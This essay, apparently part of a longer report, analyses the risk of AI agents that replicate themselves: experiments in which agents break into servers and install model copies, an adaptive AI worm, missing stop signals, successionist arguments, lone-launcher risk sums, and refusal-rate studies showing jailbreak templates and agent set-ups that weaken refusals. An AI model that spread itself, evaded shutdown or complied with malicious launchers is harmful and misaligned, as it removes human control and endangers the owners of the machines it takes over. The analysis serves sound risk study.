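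Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the highest success rate, at 81%, but the model it installed was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. GPT-5.4 installed Qwen too, because outside users can't download the weights of Claude or GPT-5.4. The 81% therefore measures how often Claude could break into an easy target and set up another company's model there, not whether Claude itself could spread. A malicious launcher might not care about the difference, because the Qwen copies would keep running even if Anthropic closed the account behind the first agent.

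The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run they didn't refuse, but they usually failed to transfer the weights or get the copied model to answer. The rise therefore mostly reflects progress at installing software, and it is weak evidence of how these models would do against a well-defended server.

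### Four machines on three continents

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make more copies outside the isolated network. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine and installed a copy, which did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. Each copy received the original prompt from the one before it. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the chain.

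The prompt contained no information about later targets, but the researchers had configured each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next machine. No copy had to search for a target. The chain shows that agents can spread this way, but not that they usually would. If each step had a 33% chance of working, three in a row would succeed about one time in 27.

Persistence improves the odds, because a copy that fails can try again. On average, the number of copies grows if:

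*attempts each copy makes before someone stops it × chance that an attempt succeeds > 1*

At a 33% success rate, each copy needs more than three attempts on average to replicate. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that survived for about four hours would probably have enough time to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. However, the calculation favours the agent because it assumes that every copy can always reach another vulnerable machine.

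Palisade's public simulator uses the same assumption. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulated Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit. That limit is very generous, because the model that Claude installed in real tests succeeded in only 19% of its own runs.

Cost would deter few launchers. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two of the newer H100s, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. The launcher pays for only the first machine, since the owners of the machines the agent spreads to pay for those.

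### Easy targets and heavy files

The researchers built the target websites and gave each a single, easily exploited flaw. The servers had none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection, and stored login details where real sites rarely keep them. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said that such test environments are often "like soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He still thought this was probably the first demonstration of an AI model breaking into a new server and copying itself there.

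O'Reilly also argued that an agent would be easy to detect because of the amount of data it would have to send through a company's network after every break-in. A copy of the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence agreed that size was a practical obstacle. He said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest, could not currently replicate itself because it needs too much computing power.

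Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people run AI models. This is a fair answer, because a copy can run only on servers with powerful graphics processors, and their owners often move large models around. The agent's bigger problem is finding a vulnerable server of this kind, because few servers on the internet have suitable hardware and fewer still are vulnerable. Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main bottleneck, and they didn't test whether an agent could do it.

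An agent could spread without copying its model's weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that text files of about 50 kilobytes define an OpenClaw agent, less than a two-millionth of the size of the larger Qwen copy. An agent like MJ Rathbun could copy its files to another server and keep using a commercial model from there. Hardly anyone would notice the transfer, but the model's provider could still cut off the copies, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT.

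### A worm in Toronto and a model on TV boxes

Two later experiments addressed some of Palisade's limits. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, and conventional worms rely on a fixed set of flaws that defenders can patch. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The team, led from the University of Toronto, ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines (61.8% of the network), and the longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

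The worm didn't need a powerful graphics processor on every machine, because copies on weaker devices used a model on a stronger machine that the worm had already taken over. This let it use many more machines, though the weaker copies could no longer plan if defenders found all the stronger ones. Guan and colleagues had again planted vulnerabilities throughout the network. They had also designed an agent program for the task, whereas Palisade used general-purpose ones, so the worm is probably better evidence of what a skilled team can do than of what a hobbyist could.

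On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether models could spread across cheap household devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and that it ran slowly. They also gave agents a simulated network of eight computers and told them to spread. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight computers in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the sequence.

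The models that could run on household gadgets couldn't yet spread, and the open-weight model that could spread was larger. Anthropic expects small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though this projection is rough. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the tests left out some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that the target machines required no password, and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate the headline claim.

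Anthropic's researchers expect such an agent to spread slowly, with "a doubling time of days", which would give defenders a chance. They point to Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked household devices. Quarantining infected homes cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when internet providers didn't notify customers. At a steady pace, the quarantine halved the number of infections about every four days. An agent that doubled every three days would spread faster than a clean-up at that rate could remove it, while one that doubled every six would shrink, so the researchers' estimate allows for either outcome. An AI agent might also be harder to remove than Mirai, since it could adapt to the clean-up.

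### Does a launcher face fewer barriers?

Air and colleagues argue that an agent that starts copying itself on its own initiative faces more barriers than a self-replicating agent that a person deliberately releases. The agent acting alone would have to steal its own weights from the developer or recreate them, and the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure, whereas a person launching an agent can download an open-weight model.

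The clearest advantage of a deliberate launch is that a launcher who wants the agent to spread can tell it to. Kurtzer complained that Anthropic had explicitly told its agents to spread, and Live Science raised the same point about Palisade. This is a good objection to the idea that AI is about to break loose by itself, but it doesn't rule out the spread of a deliberately launched agent. The launcher can also provide the first machine, restart the agent after a failure, and use further training to remove an open-weight model's refusals.

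The argument about stolen weights is weaker because it compares someone launching an open-weight model with a commercial model acting alone. An open-weight agent that began copying itself unprompted would have its weights on the machine where it was running, or on one it could reach. Palisade's Qwen agents copied theirs from such a machine. Commercial models face the barrier of having to steal their weights, whether or not a person told them to spread.

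Once the agent has left its first machine, most of the remaining obstacles are the same in both cases. Each copy still has to find a vulnerable machine with enough computing power and avoid detection. A launcher could help by choosing targets, but would have to stay involved and might leave evidence. Air and colleagues are probably right that deliberate launching is easier, mainly because the launcher gives the agent its instruction and a head start. Their experiment doesn't test the comparison directly, because every agent had been told to replicate. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that he knew of nobody who had released a self-copying agent with a locally run model outside a laboratory.

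### Keeping a way to stop the copies

Palisade could end its chain at any time because it controlled all four machines. Air and colleagues warn that outside a laboratory there would be "no single off switch". Guan and colleagues similarly say that removing any one machine wouldn't stop their worm on the others.

But a launcher can decide in advance to keep control. Guan and colleagues built features into their worm to contain its spread, and a launcher could likewise make every copy check for a stop signal before doing anything else. Copies inherit the program and the prompt, so they would normally inherit the check too. The check could still fail if a copy lost its connection or rewrote its own files, as OpenClaw agents can. A launcher who wants an unstoppable agent would leave the check out, but might later want to stop the agent.

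Without a stop signal, the launcher has no special power over the copies. The owners of the infected machines could still wipe them, and internet providers could disconnect those machines, so losing the ability to recall the agent wouldn't by itself mean losing control. But the owners and providers would have to find copies faster than new ones appeared, and for Palisade's chain they would have to do so across four countries and four legal systems.

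## People who want AI to replace humanity

Releasing a self-copying agent without a stop signal means accepting whatever the copies do, which few people would be willing to do. But some researchers, writers and investors believe it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading intelligence. Journalists have started calling them successionists. Most of their arguments give no reason to launch an agent that nobody can recall, even though they might seem the most likely people to do it.

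### Expecting, accepting, welcoming and forcing

A person can expect AI to replace humanity, accept that prospect, welcome it because they think the world that follows will be better in some way, or try to make it happen. Someone who merely expects it isn't a successionist, and only someone trying to make it happen poses an immediate danger to others.

In a summer 2026 interview with The Economist, summarised in Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*, Musk predicted that humanity would lose meaningful control to AI in about ten years and compared people to chimpanzees. He put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20%. He concluded that nobody can realistically stop the technology, so it's better to keep building it and hope.

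Elon Musk's position became less clear on 5 October 2026, when he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Musk had used the same image in 2014 to express a fear. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the post as recasting that warning and adds that he still talks about AI's dangers. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects reactions from people who took the post as a wish to replace humanity. It does sound welcoming, but Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

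Some people who build AI accept replacement without wanting it. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes someone at a big AI lab who thinks a hopefully benevolent AI will rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he preferred it to everybody dying. A researcher at another major AI company told Vox, for *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), that he was "okay with it" if no humans survived, because AI systems learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

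Humanity could lose control to AI without dying out, and more people defend that outcome than extinction. People in the industry now argue about "handoverism", which means planning to let AI systems take charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak both reject it. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a better plan, apart from not building superintelligent AI.

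Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly welcomes AI replacing humanity, but the evidence is secondhand, and he doesn't seem to have set out the view himself. Vox repeats a story in which Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for siding with humans against digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue at a party, gives a fuller version in his book *Life 3.0*, in which Page calls digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Neither man is a neutral witness, since Musk was arguing against Page and Tegmark campaigns about AI risk.

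None of these people appears to have called for replacing anyone against their will. A biologist at a gathering Vox's reporter attended came closest. He wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, then to "take it off the leash", and he expected only a select group of people to make it through.

### Children of the mind

The case for succession began with Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring, inheriting its culture instead of its genes. Parents generally hope their children will outdo them. In the later *Robot*, he wrote that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Before that, he expected people to have a comfortable retirement, looked after for a while by tame superintelligences.

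The economist Robin Hanson takes the family relationship literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. In general Darwinian theory, a descendant is anything that inherits features from an earlier thing and tends to pass them on. Human evolution has been mostly cultural for hundreds of thousands of years, and AI systems are absorbing nearly all the culture they can. Hanson concludes that they count as descendants, and unusually promising ones. A reader replied that people care about humanity and particular people they know, but rarely about descendants as such.

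Richard Sutton has made the most careful argument that succession will happen. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession", he urged people to embrace and prepare for succession rather than resist it. That year he also argued, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that it may be desirable and even necessary to grant advanced agents autonomy one day. He set out the reasoning in 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

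1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI. Patel accepted all four steps.

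Richard Sutton's claim that researchers will figure out intelligence is easy to grant, because it has no deadline. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he had put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. His claim that researchers won't stop there is less secure, because it assumes nobody will stop them. He thinks nobody will because humanity has no common view, but governments can ban one activity without agreeing on how to run the world. Countries that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence may well fail, since superintelligence promises profit and military power and would be much harder to give up than a refrigerant, but that doesn't make superintelligence inevitable.

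Musk's comparison of humans with chimpanzees is a better test of the claim about intelligence and power than a comparison between people. Chimpanzees have lost most of their forest even though humans mostly bear them no ill will. The claim looks doubtful when applied to people, because heads of state are seldom the cleverest people in their countries, but people differ only slightly in intelligence.

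Even if every step holds, the conclusion leaves room for augmented humans, so it doesn't establish that AI will replace humanity. Sutton also has separate reasons for welcoming whatever comes. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a great scientific achievement and would begin a new stage in the history of the universe, which went from dust to stars, then to planets, to life, and now to designed things. Parents make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but designers who understood it could alter it deliberately and quickly. He considers the current state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. He also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

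### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises symposiums on AI replacing humanity, thinks AI builders should aim for a "worthy successor". In a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he describes this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

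Faggella wants a successor to have consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He has criticised the race between AI companies partly because a machine built in a rush might have neither.

At the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He said the flame may be the rarest thing in the universe and humanity may not be its best carrier. If AI could carry it much further and have better experiences than any human has had, he asked, why not let it? The audience, which according to Vox included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, applauded loudly.

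The argument from expanding moral concern is probably the strongest case for AI replacing humanity, because it starts from something most people believe. They think suffering and joy matter in a dog as well as in a person. People have extended moral concern to new groups several times, usually over the objections of those who already received it. No one expects the humans of a million years from now to look like today's, either. Successionists ask why moral concern should be limited to biological beings, and the answer "because we're human" sounds uncomfortably like earlier excuses for excluding others.

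### What accelerationists claim

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He believes that the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems and that people should help by developing advanced AI as fast as possible. Vox quotes him as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

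That sentence expresses indifference to what minds are made of, but it doesn't call for human extinction. In an early FAQ, the movement denied wanting to get rid of people and named human flourishing as a core value. Many supporters seem mainly to want faster technological progress and fewer rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", which sounds more like banter than a statement of belief.

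The British philosopher Nick Land, whose writing from the 1990s is an ancestor of e/acc, is much bleaker about people. Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) summarises an essay on him by the philosopher Vincent Lê. In that summary, capitalism for Land is a process uniquely suited to ending the human species and producing an artificial superintelligence. Science and Culture is hostile to Land and relies on Lê's interpretation, but Land's own best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", fits it well enough. He welcomes the outcome and leaves the work to markets. (A separate, white supremacist movement also calls itself accelerationist. It wants to bring on a race war through violence.)

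### What about the people already here?

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A galaxy of blissful machines does nothing for a thirty-year-old woman who wants to see her daughter grow up. Successionists can answer that replacement needn't kill anyone. People might live out the comfortable retirement Moravec described and have fewer children, or merge with the machines.

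In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that superior beings would have no reason to keep a species that was useless to them and used up resources they could spend better. Torres may well be right about the incentives, but the argument assumes that the successors would care only about usefulness, whereas humans protect some animals that are useless to them, even though they exterminate others.

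Torres's main objection there is to the word "successionism," which they think hides a larger group who want humans to become posthuman. Torres cites Altman, who has talked about merging with machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations. Torres expects biological humans to die out in that case too, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say they should. Judging by what Altman and Amodei have said themselves, neither is a successionist.

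### An empty universe, or a badly chosen one

The successor might have no experiences at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Faggella requires the successor to be conscious, which is meant to rule this out. The condition is sensible, but nobody can currently tell whether an AI meets it, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

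Choosing the successor's values is no easier, since short definitions of what matters tend to fail when a machine pursues them to the limit. A machine told to maximize complexity, for example, could produce random noise, which is maximally complex by a standard mathematical measure. Faggella uses his own term, "potentia". David Shapiro, who used to believe in succession, writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that, as far as he can tell, it means "the spark of life". That definition is too vague to fail in the same way, but it also rules out little.

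Sutton raised a fair difficulty for everyone when he asked Patel whether there are values that all people agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents can still give their children a good education, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without first settling what true morality is. He also pointed out that being our descendants doesn't make successors safe to hand power to. The Nazis were human, and nobody would feel relaxed about handing power to a future generation of them.

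### Consent and the prospect of war

Sutton's wish for voluntary change fits badly with his argument that change is inevitable. If no organisation can speak for humanity, none can consent on its behalf, and a change that will happen whatever people want isn't voluntary. He observed that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs either, but that doesn't justify creating something else they can't influence. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that he would want to know which kind was being proposed before agreeing to it.

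Torres claims, without offering a survey, that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want AI to take over. This is very likely true of the majority.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, predicted that this disagreement would end in war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called future godlike machines "artilects" and divided people into three groups. Cosmists would build artilects even if humanity might not survive, Terrans would try to stop them, and Cyborgists would try to become artilects themselves. De Garis argued that the Terrans would have to attack before the machines existed, because afterwards they would certainly lose, and he thought that late twenty-first-century weapons would kill billions. He sympathised with the Cosmists. They are a clear example of people willing to build such machines over others' objections, although de Garis was forecasting such a group rather than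 documenting one.

Torres describes a similar conflict as a hypothesis about what might happen, and says they support nothing beyond debate and persuasion.

### From "inevitable" to "good"

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton describes AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that people should embrace it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can have good reason to delay something inevitable, as they do with death. Sutton was more cautious with Patel, admitting that succession could turn out well or badly. But NUS News quotes him calling the result of creating superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good", which is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel.

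A defender could say that if a successor is coming anyway, people will do better to prepare for it than to panic. That is reasonable advice, but it is also a reason to care a great deal about which successor arrives. Faggella's conditions address that concern, unlike Sutton's cosmic history.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the idea appeals to people close to AI development because they feel a strain between their work and what they fear it may lead to. On this account, they want a story in which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good, and successionism provides one. Kulveit thinks people more often ease the strain by telling themselves that the good guys should build advanced AI first. The appeal of such a story may explain why people at AI companies attend Faggella's events, but it doesn't show that they are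 mistaken.

### Wanting everyone dead

A successionist cares about something meant to outlast humanity, whereas an omnicidal person wants to kill everyone, for whatever reason, and may not mind if nothing comes afterwards.

In the 2018 article "Who would destroy the world?", Torres sorted such people by motive. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that a violent end of the world is part of a divine plan. Misguided ethicists conclude from a moral theory that humanity should go extinct, typically because ending all life would end all suffering. Ecoterrorists see humanity as a disease of the planet. Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons, such as rage. Torres's example is Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school shooters, who wrote that he wanted humanity extinct.

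Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the usual example of apocalyptic terrorism. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The group had trained chemists, its own laboratories and a lot of money, and had already failed to cause mass deaths with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Aum was ready to kill enormous numbers of people, but it doesn't seem to have wanted human extinction. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming but expected his followers to survive it, and the immediate purpose of the subway attack seems to have been to disrupt a police raid.

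A more recent attacker more closely resembled the misguided ethicist. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The FBI called the attack terrorism and said that he had "nihilistic ideations". In a recording that investigators examined, the speaker complained that he had been brought into the world without his consent. Prosecutors later charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying chemicals for the bomb, and said that the two shared extreme views against human procreation. Park died in custody that June, before he could be tried.

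The FBI said Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives, but he carried out the attack himself. He objected to the existence of life, but he attacked a single clinic, and its stored embryos survived.

### Why a believer would wait

There is no public record of a successionist launching an agent with a destructive goal, but the record is thin because several launchers have stayed anonymous. ChaosGPT's launcher gave the agent the goal of immortality, but justified destroying humanity by calling humans a threat to the planet, which is an ecoterrorist's reason, not a successionist's. Nothing suggests that the launcher believed it. The makers of Spore.fun and Automaton wanted agents to live independently of people, but accounts of those projects don't show that they wanted people gone.

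For most successionists, launching a crude agent would be self-defeating. Sutton thinks succession will happen without anybody forcing it, and objects to imposing it. Land expects markets to bring it about. Supporters of e/acc who want fewer rules would be worse off, because governments would respond to a deadly attack by imposing the strictest AI rules yet.

Faggella's view that the torch has to pass to something better gives the clearest reason to wait. An agent built to send phishing emails or copy itself across TV boxes isn't a plausible candidate. Present-day AI also depends on people to run power stations, make chips and replace failed parts, so an agent that somehow killed everyone would soon stop running too. If humans are the only beings that carry the flame, nothing would be left to carry it.

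These reasons may not restrain everyone who likes the idea of AI replacing humanity. Someone who already hates people could use the language of succession to make their hatred sound like philosophy, without caring whether the successor was worthy. Others might believe that any machine mind is an improvement, or that a crude agent would evolve into a better one if people left it alone.

A kinder motive may be more likely to lead to a launch. Vox reports that successionists think it is wrong to suppress AI. Suppose a student who wishes nobody harm comes to believe that the model she talks to every evening is a prisoner. She can't free a commercial model, so she downloads an open-weight one, pays for a server, and tells the agent to do whatever it wants. She then throws away the password so that she can't shut it down if she changes her mind.

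## The argument that one launcher is enough

Someone who meant harm would need nobody's agreement, just like the student who throws away her password. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that one such person could cause a loss of control, and would need only to "unleash a capable, unsafeguarded AI agent". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call ChaosGPT impotent but think it hints at what a more sophisticated agent might attempt if told to "survive and spread".

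They imagine such an agent using the methods of North Korea, which has made billions from hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It would copy itself to scattered data centres, steal money for larger projects, and blackmail people who opposed it. In what they call a simplified baseline, it would then hack humanoid robots, use them to release a mixture of bioweapons, and slowly rebuild the infrastructure it needs.

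If "capable" means able to defeat everyone who tries to stop the agent, the claim is true almost by definition. The dispute is over whether one person will be able to obtain such an agent while nobody else has the means to stop it. Losing control of an agent also does not always lead to catastrophe. For example, an agent that nobody could stop but that only sent junk email would not threaten civilisation.

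### Bostrom's residual and Bengio's genocidal human

This argument predates AI agents. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks cities would soon start being destroyed, because in a large population somebody will do almost anything out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8.3 billion.

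Even if bombs were easy to make, hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city to end civilisation. Bostrom also describes a germ that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions from a single release. If such a germ were possible, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one group would need to succeed only once. An agent that copies itself is more like the germ than the bomb, because the damage doesn't depend on how much one launcher can do.

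Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none is coming. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, responded to the idea before its formal publication. He doubted that technology is heading towards easy mass destruction and warned against relying too much on governance to prevent it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, applied the reasoning to AI in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May 2023, a few weeks after ChaosGPT. He describes a "genocidal human" who gives a superintelligent AI the explicit goal of destroying humanity. He writes that rage, hatred and psychosis have always existed, but individuals have generally lacked the means to act on them at that scale. If a recipe for a dangerous AI became public, and the code and hardware were cheap enough, one or a few such people would be enough. He adds that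 AI is fortunately not yet that powerful.

### Five premises and a sum

The argument needs five things to be true:

1. Many people have access to an agent.
2. A few of them want mass destruction.
3. The model accepts the goal.
4. The agent is capable enough to achieve it.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The last three can be combined into a success rate, the share of launches that end in catastrophe. If each launch is independent of the others, then:

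*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − yearly launch rate × success rate)^(people × years)*

Suppose a million people have access to a suitable agent, and each has a one in a million chance of launching it destructively in any given year. That makes about ten launches in ten years. If 1% of launches succeed, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%. If 10% succeed, it is about 63%. These inputs are invented, as are those in the table, which uses the same launch rate and time period.

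| People with access | 0.1% of launches succeed | 1% succeed | 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Multiplying the number of people by ten has the same effect as multiplying the agents' success rate by ten, so the formula doesn't favour any one input. In practice the success rate matters most, because it is the least known and can change the fastest. It was zero for ChaosGPT and might still be zero for every agent available today, but it might rise quickly with a new generation of models, whereas the number of people who want to kill everyone probably changes slowly.

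Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 to 10%, whereas in the sum above, halving the launch rate nearly halves the risk, from 9.5% to 4.9%. The results differ because Bostrom treats the destructiveness of the technology as unknown. Devastation might take one willing person, or ten, or ten thousand, and he considers each possibility roughly equally likely. Halving the residual then helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one. If a single person is enough, 4,000 potential attackers are hardly better than 8,000.

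In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio is more hopeful, writing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is consistent with the calculation above, where the risk falls from 9.5% to about 0.01% if 1,000 people have access instead of a million. But the restriction would have to keep out the people most determined to get around it. If it excluded 999,000 harmless users and none of the dangerous ones, the risk wouldn't change.

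### Launches that are not independent

The formula is correct only if launches succeed or fail independently, but launchers may all be using the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the best available model is good enough, in which case every launch works, and otherwise none does. The risk is then about 1% whether there are ten launches or a hundred, while the formula gives roughly 10% for ten.

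Bengio allows for this by giving separate probabilities to four statements:

*risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)*

A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is the chance that someone then deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal. C is the chance that someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by making self-preservation a strong goal. D is the chance that existing defences hold. With invented values of 50%, 80%, 50% and 90%, the risk is 4.5%. If nobody learns to build such AI at that price, the number of willing launchers makes no difference. C includes launchers who aren't malicious, such as people who release agents to survive on their own.

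Launches can also influence one another. Bostrom expects more people to consider an act of destruction once somebody has made it famous, so a spectacular attack could inspire several imitations. A failed attack might have the opposite effect by showing defenders what to fix.

The success rate also will not stay constant for ten years. If it were zero for nine years and 10% in the tenth, the total risk would still be 9.5%, all in the final year. Nine years of failed launches would look reassuring, but nobody could use them to estimate the risk in the tenth.

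### Will the model accept the goal?

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents, covering fraud, harassment, terrorism and eight other kinds of harm. One task asked the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The tools were simulated, so the agents sent no real emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of requests, GPT-4o refused 48.9%, and Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1%.

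When the researchers put the same requests into a standard template for getting around safety training, Claude's refusal rate fell to 16.7% and GPT-4o's to 13.6%. The agents also remained competent, with Claude scoring about as well on the tasks it no longer refused as on harmless versions of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the tasks were fairly easy and didn't test advanced autonomous abilities, so the results measure the agents' willingness to comply much more than how dangerous they are.

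The models in that study are now old. Developers test newer models for malicious use as agents and include the results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with a model. According to *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a blog post about Claude Opus 4.6, with no additional protections Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 86% of malicious computer tasks, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each refused 88%. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) that the model refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

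An 88% refusal rate is a weaker barrier against a launcher who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of getting past the model's refusals, a launcher who tried ten times would have a 72% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are probably less independent, because a model that has refused a request is likely to refuse it again. The developer would also have ten chances to notice the account.

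Refusals also depend on how the agent works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its standard safety training is "likely less effective in GUI settings", where the model operates windows and buttons instead of answering in text. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks when the agent program gave them no explicit way to do so. With a safety check and an explicit refusal action added, both models refused over 90% of the time and still completed nearly all the harmless tasks. GPT-4o had refused about half the tasks in AgentHarm with a simpler program, so its complete lack of refusals here partly reflects the particular set-up. But the launcher chooses the program, and a malicious launcher has no reason to choose one that makes refusing easy.

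The launcher also chooses the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biological research questions to chat models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of them, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%, and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Some of the questions had legitimate uses, so a higher refusal rate isn't necessarily better. But a launcher with a bad purpose needs only one model that complies. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, the large open model Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2% of misuse tasks at the first step. GPT-5.4 refused the most, but its highest rate in any category was 51.3%, for harassment and abuse. The other commercial agents caught some openly malicious tasks but mostly missed those that hid the harm behind an ordinary-looking action.

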